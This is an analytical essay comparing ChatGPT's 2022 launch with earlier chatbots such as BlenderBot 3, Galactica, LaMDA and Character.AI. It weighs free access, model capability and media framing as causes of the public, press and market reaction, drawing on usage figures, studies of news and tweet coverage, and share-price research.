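The models were producing a great deal of text long before ChatGPT, much of it inside other companies' search boxes and writing tools, whose users may not have known they were using a language model. Comparing the number of ChatGPT users with the number of API developers would exaggerate the change, because it would leave out the people who used those 300 applications. Nobody published a count of them.

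Sign-ups are a fairer comparison. ChatGPT reached a million in five days, about 150 times as fast as GPT-3, which took 24 months. However, both figures come from OpenAI, and a sign-up shows only that someone was curious enough to register.

The most repeated figure for the following weeks is 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which Gergely includes in his timeline without saying how it was calculated. It was an outside estimate that analysts at the bank UBS based on web-traffic data. Traffic data count visits, so analysts have to work out how many came from the same people. In a 31-day month, a site with 10 million visitors a day could have anywhere from 10 million users, if the same people return every day, to 310 million, if nobody returns. Someone who uses both a phone and a laptop may also be counted twice.

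On 6 November 2023, Altman announced 100 million *weekly* users, a firmer number than the January estimate. Weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use, since anyone who uses a product in a given week also counts for the month. The announcement makes the estimate more believable but doesn't confirm it, because ChatGPT had ten months to grow in between. Even if the true January figure was only a third of the estimate, ChatGPT would have reached more than 30 million people in two months.

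### An illustration of how steps multiply

Some simple arithmetic shows how removing a few steps could produce growth on this scale. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 10 million people hear of a tool and 30 percent of them register. Of those, 10 percent accept a service that charges by use, and 10 percent of the remainder manage to write a prompt that gets a useful answer. The number of successful users is

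10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 30,000.

If the tool becomes free and needs no special prompt, the last two steps disappear:

10,000,000 × 0.30 = 3,000,000.

The number of users rises a hundredfold while the model's capability stays the same. The factor is 1 / (0.10 × 0.10), so it doesn't depend on how many people heard of the tool or registered, but it depends heavily on the two shares that the change removes. If half the people passed each of those steps, removing both would raise the number of users only fourfold. The steps may also filter out the same people. Those willing to pay for an unfamiliar technical service are probably better than average at prompting it, and if half of them succeeded, the gain would be twentyfold. On the other hand, satisfied users tell their friends, so more people would hear of the tool.

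For ChatGPT, the example overstates the effect of access, because OpenAI removed the prompt-writing step partly by training the model. With these invented numbers, making the tool free would by itself raise use tenfold. The other factor of ten would come from the chat window and the training together, in unknown proportions.

OpenAI expanded access to its image generator, DALL-E 2, earlier the same year. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) records 200 invited artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022, new users joining at 1,000 a week in April, and more than 1.5 million users in September. That rise of at least 7,500 times in about six months mostly reflects how tightly OpenAI had restricted access at the start. But over a million of these people joined after OpenAI had introduced pricing, with some free credits each month. Charging for use evidently did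 not put off the public when a short description was enough to get a picture. This suggests that the Playground's difficulty and obscurity held people back more than its prices did.

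## Free chatbots that caused no comparable shock

Meta, which owns Facebook, opened a free chat page on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. If difficulty and obscurity kept people away from the Playground, a free page from a famous company should have drawn them in. Character.AI, a start-up, opened another in September, and Meta put its science model Galactica online in November. None of the three set off school bans or an emergency at a rival company. They are the closest thing to a test of what free access does with a different model.

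### BlenderBot 3

Meta's August release, BlenderBot 3, used the company's own language model, which had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. According to *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the model first determined whether to search the web. If so, it wrote a query, copied a useful passage from the results and composed a reply around it. It also stored facts about the user, for example that they had a black cat. ChatGPT could not search the web at launch, so BlenderBot 3 had an advantage on recent news.

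Meta let only adults in the United States use BlenderBot 3, and they had to acknowledge that it was for "research and entertainment purposes only", according to Meta AI's launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). For them, access was about as easy as ChatGPT's. They accepted the terms and went straight to a free page that looked like a messaging app. Shuster and colleagues mention "a limited ad push" to attract the first users.

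Joelle Pineau, who directed Meta's fundamental AI research, reported that BlenderBot 3 had had 70,000 conversations by 8 August, after about three days. At most 70,000 people had therefore used it, while ChatGPT had a million sign-ups in five days. Use then seems to have dropped. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports 227,637 conversations between the launch and 17 November, or about 2,200 a day, compared with 23,000 a day over the first weekend. The paper counts only conversations that users agreed to share, so the real drop was probably smaller. Even its full collection, which runs past November, contains only about 353,000 conversations.

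BlenderBot's replies were often poor. Xu and colleagues had paid online workers rate a sample of its messages, and they judged 17 percent bad. The most common faults were ignoring the user's last message and writing nonsense. An average conversation contained about 12 messages from BlenderBot, of which about two would be bad. If each message had an independent 83 percent chance of being good, only about 11 percent of conversations would have had no bad messages. The true share was probably higher, because errors probably bunched together in some conversations.

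On one narrow test, BlenderBot nevertheless compared well with text-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 model that developers were using that summer. Shuster and colleagues asked both programs about recent news and had people compare the answers. The judges found BlenderBot's answer more current in 82 percent of pairs and more specific in 76 percent. They rated the two about equal for truth and interest, and chose text-davinci-002 as the more sensible in 57 percent. The questions favoured BlenderBot because it could search the web. When crowdworkers asked BlenderBot for help with everyday tasks, they judged 65 percent of its replies good. Neither test covered long pieces of writing or program code, and the sample conversations in the paper are about topics such as yoga and pet hamsters.

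Meta also had 40 Americans talk to the program for 10 to 20 minutes each (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023, *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*). They found it very friendly, but rated their likelihood of chatting with it again at about 3 out of 5 on average. Half of them saw a simple cartoon face beside the messages, and this group gave better average ratings on every question but one. With so few people, most of those differences could be chance, but they suggest that an interface can change how good a model seems.

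Behrooz and colleagues argued that research chatbots give people little reason to talk beyond novelty or curiosity, but they put ChatGPT in the same category. ChatGPT also opened with an empty text box and no stated purpose, yet its users soon found uses for it. The lack of a set task therefore cannot by itself explain BlenderBot's failure. A more likely explanation is that people who looked for something useful to do with BlenderBot found less than ChatGPT's users did.

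Press coverage dwelt on BlenderBot's worst replies. Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which it claimed that Jews were overrepresented among America's super-rich. Pineau called the offensive replies "painful" but, as Fortune reported, insisted that public demos were needed to build robust systems. In the first days, users who gave feedback flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, or fewer than 300. Crowdworkers later put the share at 1.1 percent. Such replies were rare by either count, but they dominated the coverage, perhaps because there was little impressive output to post instead.

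### Galactica

Meta put Galactica online on 15 November 2022, fifteen days before ChatGPT, which makes it the closest comparison in time. It was more a writing program for scientists than a chatbot. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe a model with 120 billion parameters, trained on data that included 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes. In their own tests, it scored 68.2 percent on recalling scientific equations, against 49.0 percent for the latest GPT-3. It also scored 20.4 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 8.8 percent for PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size.

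The demo was free and open to the public. VentureBeat recalls that Meta promoted it as able to summarise academic literature and write encyclopedia articles, and that many people were appalled when it produced plausible falsehoods and some offensive text. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the team's 17 November announcement that it had paused the demo but would still give researchers the models. The Conversation noted that the code stayed public, though this did not help people who could not run it.

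Pineau told VentureBeat a year later that Galactica had been a research project with a "low-key release", and that people's expectations had been too far from where the research stood. She also said that Galactica made up less than other models because of its scientific training. Her account of the release conflicts with MIT Technology Review's report at the time that Meta had encouraged everyone to try the demo. The blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022) reproduces that passage.

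ChatGPT also invented facts, yet it became a success two weeks later, so that fault alone was not enough to make a free language model fail. One difference is what people wanted from each program. Meta had offered Galactica for scientific work, where invented facts do the most damage. A scientist who asks for a literature review is harmed by a false citation and is well placed to spot it, while someone who asks ChatGPT for a birthday poem doesn't need any facts.

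Galactica is weak evidence about the effect of wide public access, though, because Meta closed the demo before anyone could learn whether a wider public would find other uses for it.

The Galactica episode made Meta more cautious. When the company released its Llama model in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, explained that people "threw vitriol at our face" after Galactica and said it would destroy the fabric of society.

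### LaMDA and Character.AI

Google had a capable conversational model throughout 2022 but kept it from the public, apart from some small, restricted trials. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with up to 137 billion parameters, which Google trained on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. Crowdworkers rated whether its replies were sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting. After fine-tuning, its quality scores came close to those of human crowdworkers. It remained below human level on safety and on groundedness, the share of its factual replies that an authoritative source could support.

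LaMDA made headlines in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed it was sentient. Almost no reader could try LaMDA, and the story did not lead schools or companies to change their plans.

After ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had similar capabilities but more reputation to lose. Dean said the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because giving wrong information would harm it more, according to a CNBC story summarised in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo, drawing on the same story, reported that Google had no plans to rush its models out.

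This explanation fits LaMDA's shortfall on safety and groundedness, which Google measured months before ChatGPT's release gave it a reason to justify itself. Google's claim to have similar capabilities is more doubtful, because executives had an obvious reason to reassure worried staff and good scores for conversation are a poor guide to usefulness. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that a program scores 70 percent for sensibleness if it answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok".

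John Schulman drew the same distinction in his 2024 interview with Patel. He said that LaMDA and Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, were "really good at chat", but that Google's published examples were mostly "fun applications" in which the model took on a persona. They were not functional enough to help him restructure his code. OpenAI's team soon noticed that its own chatbot was good at helping with code, because GPT-3.5 was strong at both language and programming.

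Schulman was describing competitors' products from their papers, after his own had outcompeted them. Google's aims were broader than he suggests, since Thoppilan and colleagues also tried LaMDA in education and content recommendation and measured how helpful it was in those roles. But his description fits BlenderBot fairly well and Character.AI very well.

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of LaMDA's creators, left Google and founded Character.AI. Its public beta let anyone chat for free with invented characters or write new ones, and a notice reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. The company trained its own model, which probably conversed at about LaMDA's level, though that is a guess based on who built it. People who enjoyed role-play took to the service. Its reach before December 2022 is uncertain, but it caused no institutional reaction comparable to the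 one ChatGPT caused.

If the guess about quality is right, Character.AI is the most informative of these cases, because it offered good conversation and free access in September 2022 without causing a comparable shock. Either it was not useful for practical tasks, or its presentation did not invite people to try them. These explanations are hard to separate, because few people would give their homework to a program whose answers are labeled as fiction, however well it might do the work.

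### What the cases have in common

| Program | Capability | Usability | Access | Framing | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Small talk and recent news | About one message in six bad | Free to adults in the US | Research and entertainment | Brief mockery, then little use |
| Galactica | Strong on scientific tests | Easy to ask, hard to trust | Free to all for three days | A tool for science | Hostile, and Meta withdrew it |
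| Character.AI | Role-play, probably near LaMDA's level | Easy for role-play | Free to all | Invented characters | A following, no alarm |
| LaMDA | Conversation rated close to human | Hardly tried by the public | Closed, apart from small trials | Research | A short debate about sentience |
| ChatGPT | Writing, code and general questions | Plain requests and corrections | Free account | An early demo of a general assistant | Alarm within weeks |

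Neither free access nor capability was enough on its own to shock institutions. BlenderBot and Character.AI were free and did not. LaMDA is a rather trivial example of capability without shock, because a model that people can't use can hardly change their behaviour. Text-davinci-002 is a better example, because anybody willing to sign up and learn the Playground could use it from the first half of 2022 and institutions were not alarmed.

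The cases don't show that access and capability together were enough to cause a shock. Galactica had both, at least for some scientific tasks, and failed. The cases also don't show that access had to be free, and DALL-E 2's growth after OpenAI began charging suggests that it did not.

Five programs are also too few to isolate a cause when they differ in so many ways. Meta, as Facebook's owner, could expect a more suspicious audience than OpenAI, which most people had never heard of. It released BlenderBot in August, before the autumn's enthusiasm for image generators had fully built up. BlenderBot's content rules were intrusive. The program changed the subject when a filter flagged a user's message as unsafe, and it gave prepared answers on some medical topics. Meta barred anyone under 18, so the program was unlikely to worry schools. Luck also matters when people try a product because others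 are talking about it, so the same chatbot released twice might take off only once.

### Dividing the credit between two causes

If the shock needed both a capable model and easy access, the question of which one caused it has no single answer, because the answer depends on which was already in place. Similarly, if a safe-deposit box needs both the bank's key and the customer's, whichever key goes in second can correctly be said to open it.

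One way to divide the credit without choosing a starting point is the Shapley rule, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for sharing the gains from cooperation. It takes every order in which the factors could be added, records how much each factor adds when its turn comes, and averages the results. Let the size of the shock be 0 with neither factor, 0 with either alone and 1 with both:

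| Order | Added by access | Added by capability |
|---|---|---|
| Access first, then capability | 0 | 1 |
| Capability first, then access | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Access and capability each get half the credit if neither has any effect alone. If their combined effect is 1, and access alone has an effect of *a* and capability alone an effect of *c*, then access gets (1 + *a* − *c*) / 2 and capability gets (1 + *c* − *a*) / 2, a gap of *a* − *c*. BlenderBot caused little shock, which suggests that *a* was small, and the calm over the developers' models suggests that *c* was too, so the split would stay close to even.

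However, the equal split depends on how the factors are listed. If price, chat window, framing and capability are listed separately, and all four were necessary for the shock, each comes last in a quarter of the orders and gets a quarter of the credit. The three that describe how OpenAI released the model now get three quarters of the credit, although the facts are the same. A Shapley share is therefore a poor basis for saying that access mattered "more than capability".

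The other approach is to fix a starting point. By mid-2022 a capable model already existed and institutions were calm. Adding access raises the effect from 0 to 1, so access gets all the credit. But someone could just as fairly start from Project December, which put a chat window on GPT-3 in 2020, and give all the credit to the better model.

The argument about ChatGPT has to start from mid-2022 because it is meant to show whether a release can shock society when the models have barely improved since the last one. A company deciding on a release always starts from the models that already exist. What the shock required in total since 2020 matters for history, but not for that decision.

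Between mid-2022 and ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI also trained its model to be easier to talk to, so free access gets all the credit for the shock only if that training made no difference. Let *s* be the share of the shock that text-davinci-002 would have caused in a free chat window, and assume that the newer model would have caused no shock if OpenAI had sold it only to developers. The Shapley rule then gives access (1 + *s*) / 2 of the credit and the training (1 − *s*) / 2. Access gets at least half, even if the older model would have impressed nobody. But most of the shock would have happened without the new training only if *s* is above one half.

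Schulman's interview gives some idea of its size. He told Patel that a chat window on another instruction-following model, evidently text-davinci-003, would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. He said that model was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and about its own limits. Developers had spent the summer using a different model, text-davinci-002. Schulman thought a developer allowed to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could also have come close, but only after several rounds of training, which he called "non-trivial". He was comparing the models' quality, not predicting the public's reaction, so the value of *s* for text-davinci-002 remains a matter of judgement.

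## How framing and shared attention made it a public event

A chatbot can impress many people in private without any institution reacting. A headteacher acts after hearing that pupils are using it, and a chief executive acts when investors ask about it. ChatGPT's private use probably became public in four overlapping steps. People tried it, they shared the replies that surprised them, journalists wrote about the replies and the crowd of users, and people learned that everybody around them had heard of it too.

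The evidence is clearest for the second step. For *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues extracted 93,623 prompts from screenshots of ChatGPT that people had posted by late March 2023. The largest topics were Covid vaccines (650 prompts), rap lyrics (637) and translation (583), and the ten largest made up only 5 percent of the total. That share is low partly because the sorting software leaves unusual prompts out of its topics, but users were clearly showing each other a wide range of uses. Each screenshot also showed viewers how to get the same result.

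### Common knowledge and focusing events

The fourth step matters because many decisions depend on what other people will do. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe, a game theorist, argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts are powerful because each person watching knows that the others are watching too. One example is Apple's advertisement for the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. A new kind of computer was worth more to a buyer if other people also bought it, so it helped that viewers knew how many others had seen the advertisement.

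Suppose two teachers would each like to replace take-home essays with supervised ones, but only if the other does the same. Changing together is worth 1 to each of them, and changing alone costs 2. If a teacher thinks the other will change with probability *p*, changing is worthwhile when

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 2/3.

Now suppose both have privately tried ChatGPT, and each thinks there is an even chance that the other has heard of it. Neither will act, even though both know enough about the program to do so. A front-page story could change both their decisions even if neither learned anything new from it about what ChatGPT can do.

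Chwe's theory therefore predicts that a public display will affect institutions more than private encounters by the same number of people. That fits the calm before November 2022, when much of GPT-3's output reached people inside other companies' products. However, nobody seems to have measured whether people in late 2022 believed that others knew about ChatGPT, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

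Political scientists explain sudden attention differently. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Thomas Birkland (1998) found that most natural disasters and industrial accidents change which issues dominate a field of policy, and that they can lead interest groups to mobilise. These groups then often try to widen the issue or contain it. His book *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

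Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls mainly on one place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. ChatGPT's launch was sudden and unusual, and it revealed a possible harm to people who teach or write for a living. But news of it spread over weeks, whereas everyone hears about a large earthquake within a day. The launch was at best an atypical focusing event, though the theory still usefully predicts that organised groups will respond and argue over what the event means.

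### GPT-2 and LaMDA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, explains that the company held back the larger versions because people might use them to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. OpenAI released all four versions over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The company hoped the delay would also give the public time to become more suspicious of what they read.

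OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 drew attention to the model. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) traces the dispute that followed to OpenAI's public decision "and associated press", but describes the dispute as one within the AI community. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticised the delay, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2. Few people outside the field could judge the model for themselves, because even the small version was of little use to anyone who could not run the code.

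Miyazaki and colleagues counted English-language tweets about GPT-2 and later systems up to 26 March 2023, leaving out retweets and accounts that looked automated. The daily averages below are their totals divided by the number of days since each release.

| System | Release date used | Tweets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 30,397 | 20 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 237,190 | 230 |
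| Midjourney (images) | March 2022 | 350,419 | 940 |
| Stable Diffusion (images) | August 2022 | 230,264 | 1,060 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 15,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 245,174 | 19,000 |

ChatGPT drew about 58 times as many tweets in four months as GPT-2 did in four years. The daily averages exaggerate the contrast, because they spread GPT-2's burst of publicity in 2019 over a long quiet period. GPT-3's total also includes tweets from after ChatGPT's launch, when people were discussing the whole family of models. The image generators are a fairer comparison, since the public could use them and they came out in the same year as ChatGPT. They drew far more attention than GPT-3, but far less than ChatGPT did.

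GPT-4's average covers only its first 13 days, but it is still striking because OpenAI sold that model to subscribers and did not put it in the free version of ChatGPT. By March 2023 a new model could attract intense attention without being free, perhaps because ChatGPT had led people to watch for the next one.

A Washington Post article in June 2022 started a public debate over Blake Lemoine's claim that Google's LaMDA was sentient, according to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022). The article included a confidential memo with a transcript of his sessions with the model, and Lemoine also posted the transcript on his blog. He later said his opinions about LaMDA's personhood rested on his religious beliefs. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that scientists rejected the claim because the model produces replies by completing patterns in text. The story nevertheless prompted many papers,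 according to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023). Academics were still discussing it in November.

There seems to be no count of articles or tweets about LaMDA, but *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) gives a rough upper limit on its news coverage. The paper uses AI articles from 18 news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The first period begins on 31 May 2022, so it covers the whole LaMDA affair. The collection contains about 790 articles on all AI topics from the first six months, and an average of 842 *per month* from the next six. Even if all the articles from the first period had been about LaMDA, there would still have been fewer of them than AI articles in an average month after ChatGPT's launch.

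GPT-2 and LaMDA show that a dramatic description can attract attention even when hardly anybody can use the model. But most institutions had nothing to decide as a result. It was common knowledge that Lemoine, a Google engineer, had made a claim about LaMDA after an unsettling conversation with it, but this gave schools no reason to change their homework. They had a reason by early 2023, when it was becoming common knowledge that any pupil could get an essay written for free. Common knowledge moves institutions only if it concerns something that affects their own choices, as public access to ChatGPT did.

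### How news coverage changed

Ryazanov and colleagues chose the most visited English-language news sites that did not charge for access. Eight were based in the United States, five in Britain and five in India, and they included the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The final collection had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 before ChatGPT's launch to 842 after it, a 6.4-fold increase. Ryazanov and colleagues call the increase "tenfold" in their abstract, but their averages do not support that figure.

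The increase varied by site. Fox News published only about 1 percent of its AI articles in the first six months, while BuzzFeed's coverage only tripled. At most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT, so a good deal of the new coverage was about other AI topics.

To study what the articles said about AI, the researchers used frame semantics, which describes the kinds of situation, or frames, that words call to mind. "Warn", for example, calls to mind a speaker and a topic. Software labelled about 420,000 frames in 49,120 sentences. After the launch, frames about written texts became more common and frames about pictures less so. Journalists quoted people more often and referred more to executives and political leaders. The share of frames about warning tripled.

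Articles also presented AI as a danger more often. The share with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two people read 400 sentences containing such frames and judged whether AI was the source of the danger or had another role, such as a defence against it. One reader found AI to be the source in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other found 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the shift came from mentions of particular abuses, such as fraud, but vague references to "AI risks" also roughly doubled.

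The growth in volume mattered more than the change in tone. There were about 7.6 times as many articles with a danger-related frame, because the total number of articles was 6.4 times as high and the share with such a frame was 1.19 times as high. Even if the tone had not changed, a reader would have met more than six times as many articles linking AI with danger. The number of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, also rose, from 15 to 100, while their share stayed at about 1.9 percent of the total.

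A second count suggests that much of the increase came well after the launch. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, collected headlines about AI or ChatGPT from 100 leading outlets between 23 November 2022 and 29 March 2023. She counted 173 in the eight days up to and including launch day (about 22 a day), 748 in December (24 a day) and 2,716 in February (97 a day). Holidays may have held down the December count. Ryazanov and colleagues report a clear rise from around the end of November, so the two samples differ on how quickly the press responded.

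Karanouh attributes part of the later growth to other products. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine Bing in February, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google gave limited public access to its chatbot Bard. The headlines in her cleaned dataset contained "Google" 476 times, "Microsoft" 441 times and "OpenAI" 216 times. By then the press was covering a contest between large companies at least as much as the original chatbot.

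About 81 percent of these headlines were positive or neutral by Karanouh's automatic measure. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rise in danger frames, because the two studies measured different things and a headline can report a risk in neutral words.

The press also amplified claims about what ChatGPT could do. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) analysed articles that mentioned ChatGPT in The Economist and the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail up to May 2023. Of 55 articles that touched on education, 27 included the theme of overwhelming capabilities, 19 included vulnerability, fear or existential risk, and 18 included coming job losses. Pedersen argues that this hype helped persuade students to adopt the technology. Her evidence shows that the hype existed but not that it had this effect, because she had no articles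 from before the launch and did not compare students who had read the coverage with those who had not.

### Whether politics followed the media

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) looked at who took part in the debate in Swedish newspapers. A search of the opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 found 318 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, but only 74 were really about it. Three researchers read and classified those 74. The number of such articles rose markedly from January 2023.

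Academics wrote 31 of the articles, business people 15, politicians 14 and representatives of non-governmental organisations 10. Joint teams of academics and business people wrote the rest. Concrete near-term risks were central to 31 articles, and distant or existential risks to 11. None of the politicians' articles argued about existential risk. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite was leading the debate, which was unusual for Sweden, where parties have traditionally shaped opinion.

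This fits Birkland's expectation that groups with a stake in an issue mobilise after an event. The study does not show that politicians followed the newspapers, because the researchers did not compare the dates of the articles with those of parliamentary speeches, bills or government decisions. Opinion pages also reflect what editors choose to print, and a minister can act on AI without writing for a newspaper. At most, the study suggests that Swedish politicians did not lead the public argument.

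### Whether OpenAI staged the event

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a focusing event to product launches and treats the launch of ChatGPT as a leading case. It also calls the launch a "carefully staged" media event, meaning a planned occasion that interrupts people's routines and draws a mass audience. It cites the free web page, the invitation to try the program, and the coordinated announcements on blogs, in the news and on social media.

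However, they assert this without testing it. The late decision to launch and the staff's bets on low user numbers are hard to reconcile with a planned spectacle. OpenAI staged the launch only in the sense that it built a demonstration anyone could join.

The study's own data also fit a gradual spread better than a spectacle. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, written by 1.6 million users between 30 November and 1 February. About 20 percent of the users joined in the first 12 days, which the researchers describe as strong initial interest. But those 12 days made up 19 percent of the period, so users joined at about the average rate for the whole period. The number of tweets dipped from mid-December until the new year, then grew in January after news of Microsoft's investment and a paid version.

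People whose jobs required programming tended to join the discussion early, while those whose jobs required a lot of writing tended to join later and were less positive. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, as early users largely kept their opinions. On 10 December, for instance, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. The post, which OpenAI had not planned, angered writers, editors and art directors, who objected on ethical grounds and feared for the value of creative work.

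OpenAI framed ChatGPT modestly, and most of the dramatic framing came from users and journalists. They could provide it only because access was free and the program readily gave them replies worth posting. In ChatGPT's case, framing was therefore not a separate cause that could have had the same effect with a weaker model. People had also posted BlenderBot's replies, but had mostly mocked them.

### What before-and-after counts leave open

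Counts of articles and tweets help to date the rise in attention, but they cannot show which feature of ChatGPT caused it, because the free chat window and the dialogue-trained model reached the public on the same day. The access and capability explanations both predict a rise after 30 November, so the rise does not favour either. Ryazanov and colleagues say that their method does not establish causality.

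Coverage counted over a longer period after the launch is more likely to reflect other events too. If headlines in Karanouh's sample had stayed at December's daily rate, February would have had about 680, a quarter of the actual number. The other three quarters may reflect the continuing spread of ChatGPT, the products that followed it, or both. The average of 842 articles a month may also include coverage of later events, because it runs to the end of May 2023. Some of the increase on social media was not about AI. Miyazaki and colleagues found that, after the launch, the words most typical of tweets tagged as being about AI included "memecoins" and "binance", the name of a cryptocurrency exchange, because promoters were using the popular tag to advertise.

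Comparing countries could separate some of these causes. OpenAI did not offer accounts everywhere, so people in some places could read about ChatGPT and see screenshots but could not easily try it. If attention there rose as steeply as in similar countries with access, news and shared examples would explain more of the rise than direct trial. Rauchfleisch and colleagues had tweets from 117 countries but used them to study cultural differences instead.

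## What markets, companies and governments were reacting to

The actions of investors, companies and public bodies are more useful evidence than counts of articles and tweets, because the actions have known dates and most came with stated reasons. Those reasons can show whether someone was worried about access, as when a school says its pupils can now get essays from a website, or about capability, as when a scientist says that a new model can do what no earlier one could.

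### What investors learned

In the simplest theory of financial markets, a share price already reflects everything the public knows about a company, so old news should not move it. Anyone could try a GPT-3.5 model in OpenAI's Playground from mid-2022. If ChatGPT only made familiar abilities easier to see, its launch should have had little effect on share prices.

But old news does sometimes move prices. EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company, was developing two drugs that cut off the blood supply to tumours. Its shares rose 28 percent to $15.25 on 28 November 1997, when it published results in Nature, and several newspapers covered the findings. By Friday, 1 May 1998, the price was back at about $12. That Sunday, the New York Times ran a front-page story on the same research. On Monday the shares touched $85 and closed at $51.81, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EntreMed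 Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. The repeated news raised the price by about 330 percent, nearly twelve times as much as the original publication had. The shares stayed above $30 for the next three weeks, and those of other biotechnology companies rose too.

EntreMed's chief financial officer told the newspaper that the article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new scientific findings. He had a strong incentive to claim a breakthrough, so his account is credible. Still, investors may learn from a front-page story that editors and the experts they consulted take a result seriously. EntreMed was also a tiny company whose value depended on one line of research. The case shows that attention can move a share price a long way, but the share prices of large companies followed by thousands of analysts should be harder to move.

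Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, looked for such a movement across the American stock market after ChatGPT's launch. They compared firms whose employees do work that a language model could speed up with other firms. With a fourth researcher, they refined the method in *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024).

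They began with a public database that describes 923 occupations by 19,265 tasks, such as "adjust sales scripts" for telemarketers. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo give each task a score:

- 1 if ChatGPT would at least halve the time the task takes without making the result worse (14 percent of tasks)
- 0.5 if it would do so only with extra software built around it (22 percent)
- 0 otherwise

An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, and a firm's exposure is the average for its occupations, weighted by how many employees work in each. If 60 percent of a firm's staff have jobs with an exposure of 50 percent, and the rest have jobs with 10 percent, the firm's exposure is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 percent. The average for the 2,518 firms in the study was 35 percent. Among the largest companies, IBM ranked near the top, and Starbucks and Walmart ranked near the bottom.

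The researchers then sorted the firms into five groups by exposure and tracked their shares over the eleven trading days from 30 November to 14 December 2022. The most exposed group beat the least exposed by 0.44 percentage points a day after adjusting for overall market movements, or almost 5 percent over the period. A stricter adjustment that also allowed for differences such as company size reduced the gap to 0.35 points a day. The gap remained when technology companies were excluded, at 0.38 points a day on the stricter measure, and it also appeared among firms within the same industry.

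The two groups had shown no significant difference just before the launch, and the gap did not close afterwards. A lasting gap does not prove that investors had learned something true, since EntreMed's shares also kept much of their gain for weeks. The figure also covers only eleven days and would include the effect of any other news that favoured firms with many office workers. The choice of dates is relevant to the cause, because Eisfeldt and colleagues set the length of the window partly by public attention on Twitter, where daily mentions of ChatGPT or GPT passed 100,000 within a few days and were still at 50,000 after two weeks.

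The result shows that ChatGPT's launch probably changed what investors expected, but not which expectation changed. A firm's expected gain from a new technology is roughly

chance of wide adoption × gain if adopted.

Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that a firm will soon use language models widely, and that doing so would raise its value by 25 percent. The expected gain is 2.5 percent. It rises to 7.5 percent if they see ChatGPT's popularity and raise the chance to 30 percent, or if they leave the chance at 10 percent but decide that the technology would raise the firm's value by 75 percent. Either change lifts the share price by about 5 percent, so the price alone is not enough to tell whether investors were reacting to news about adoption or about capability.

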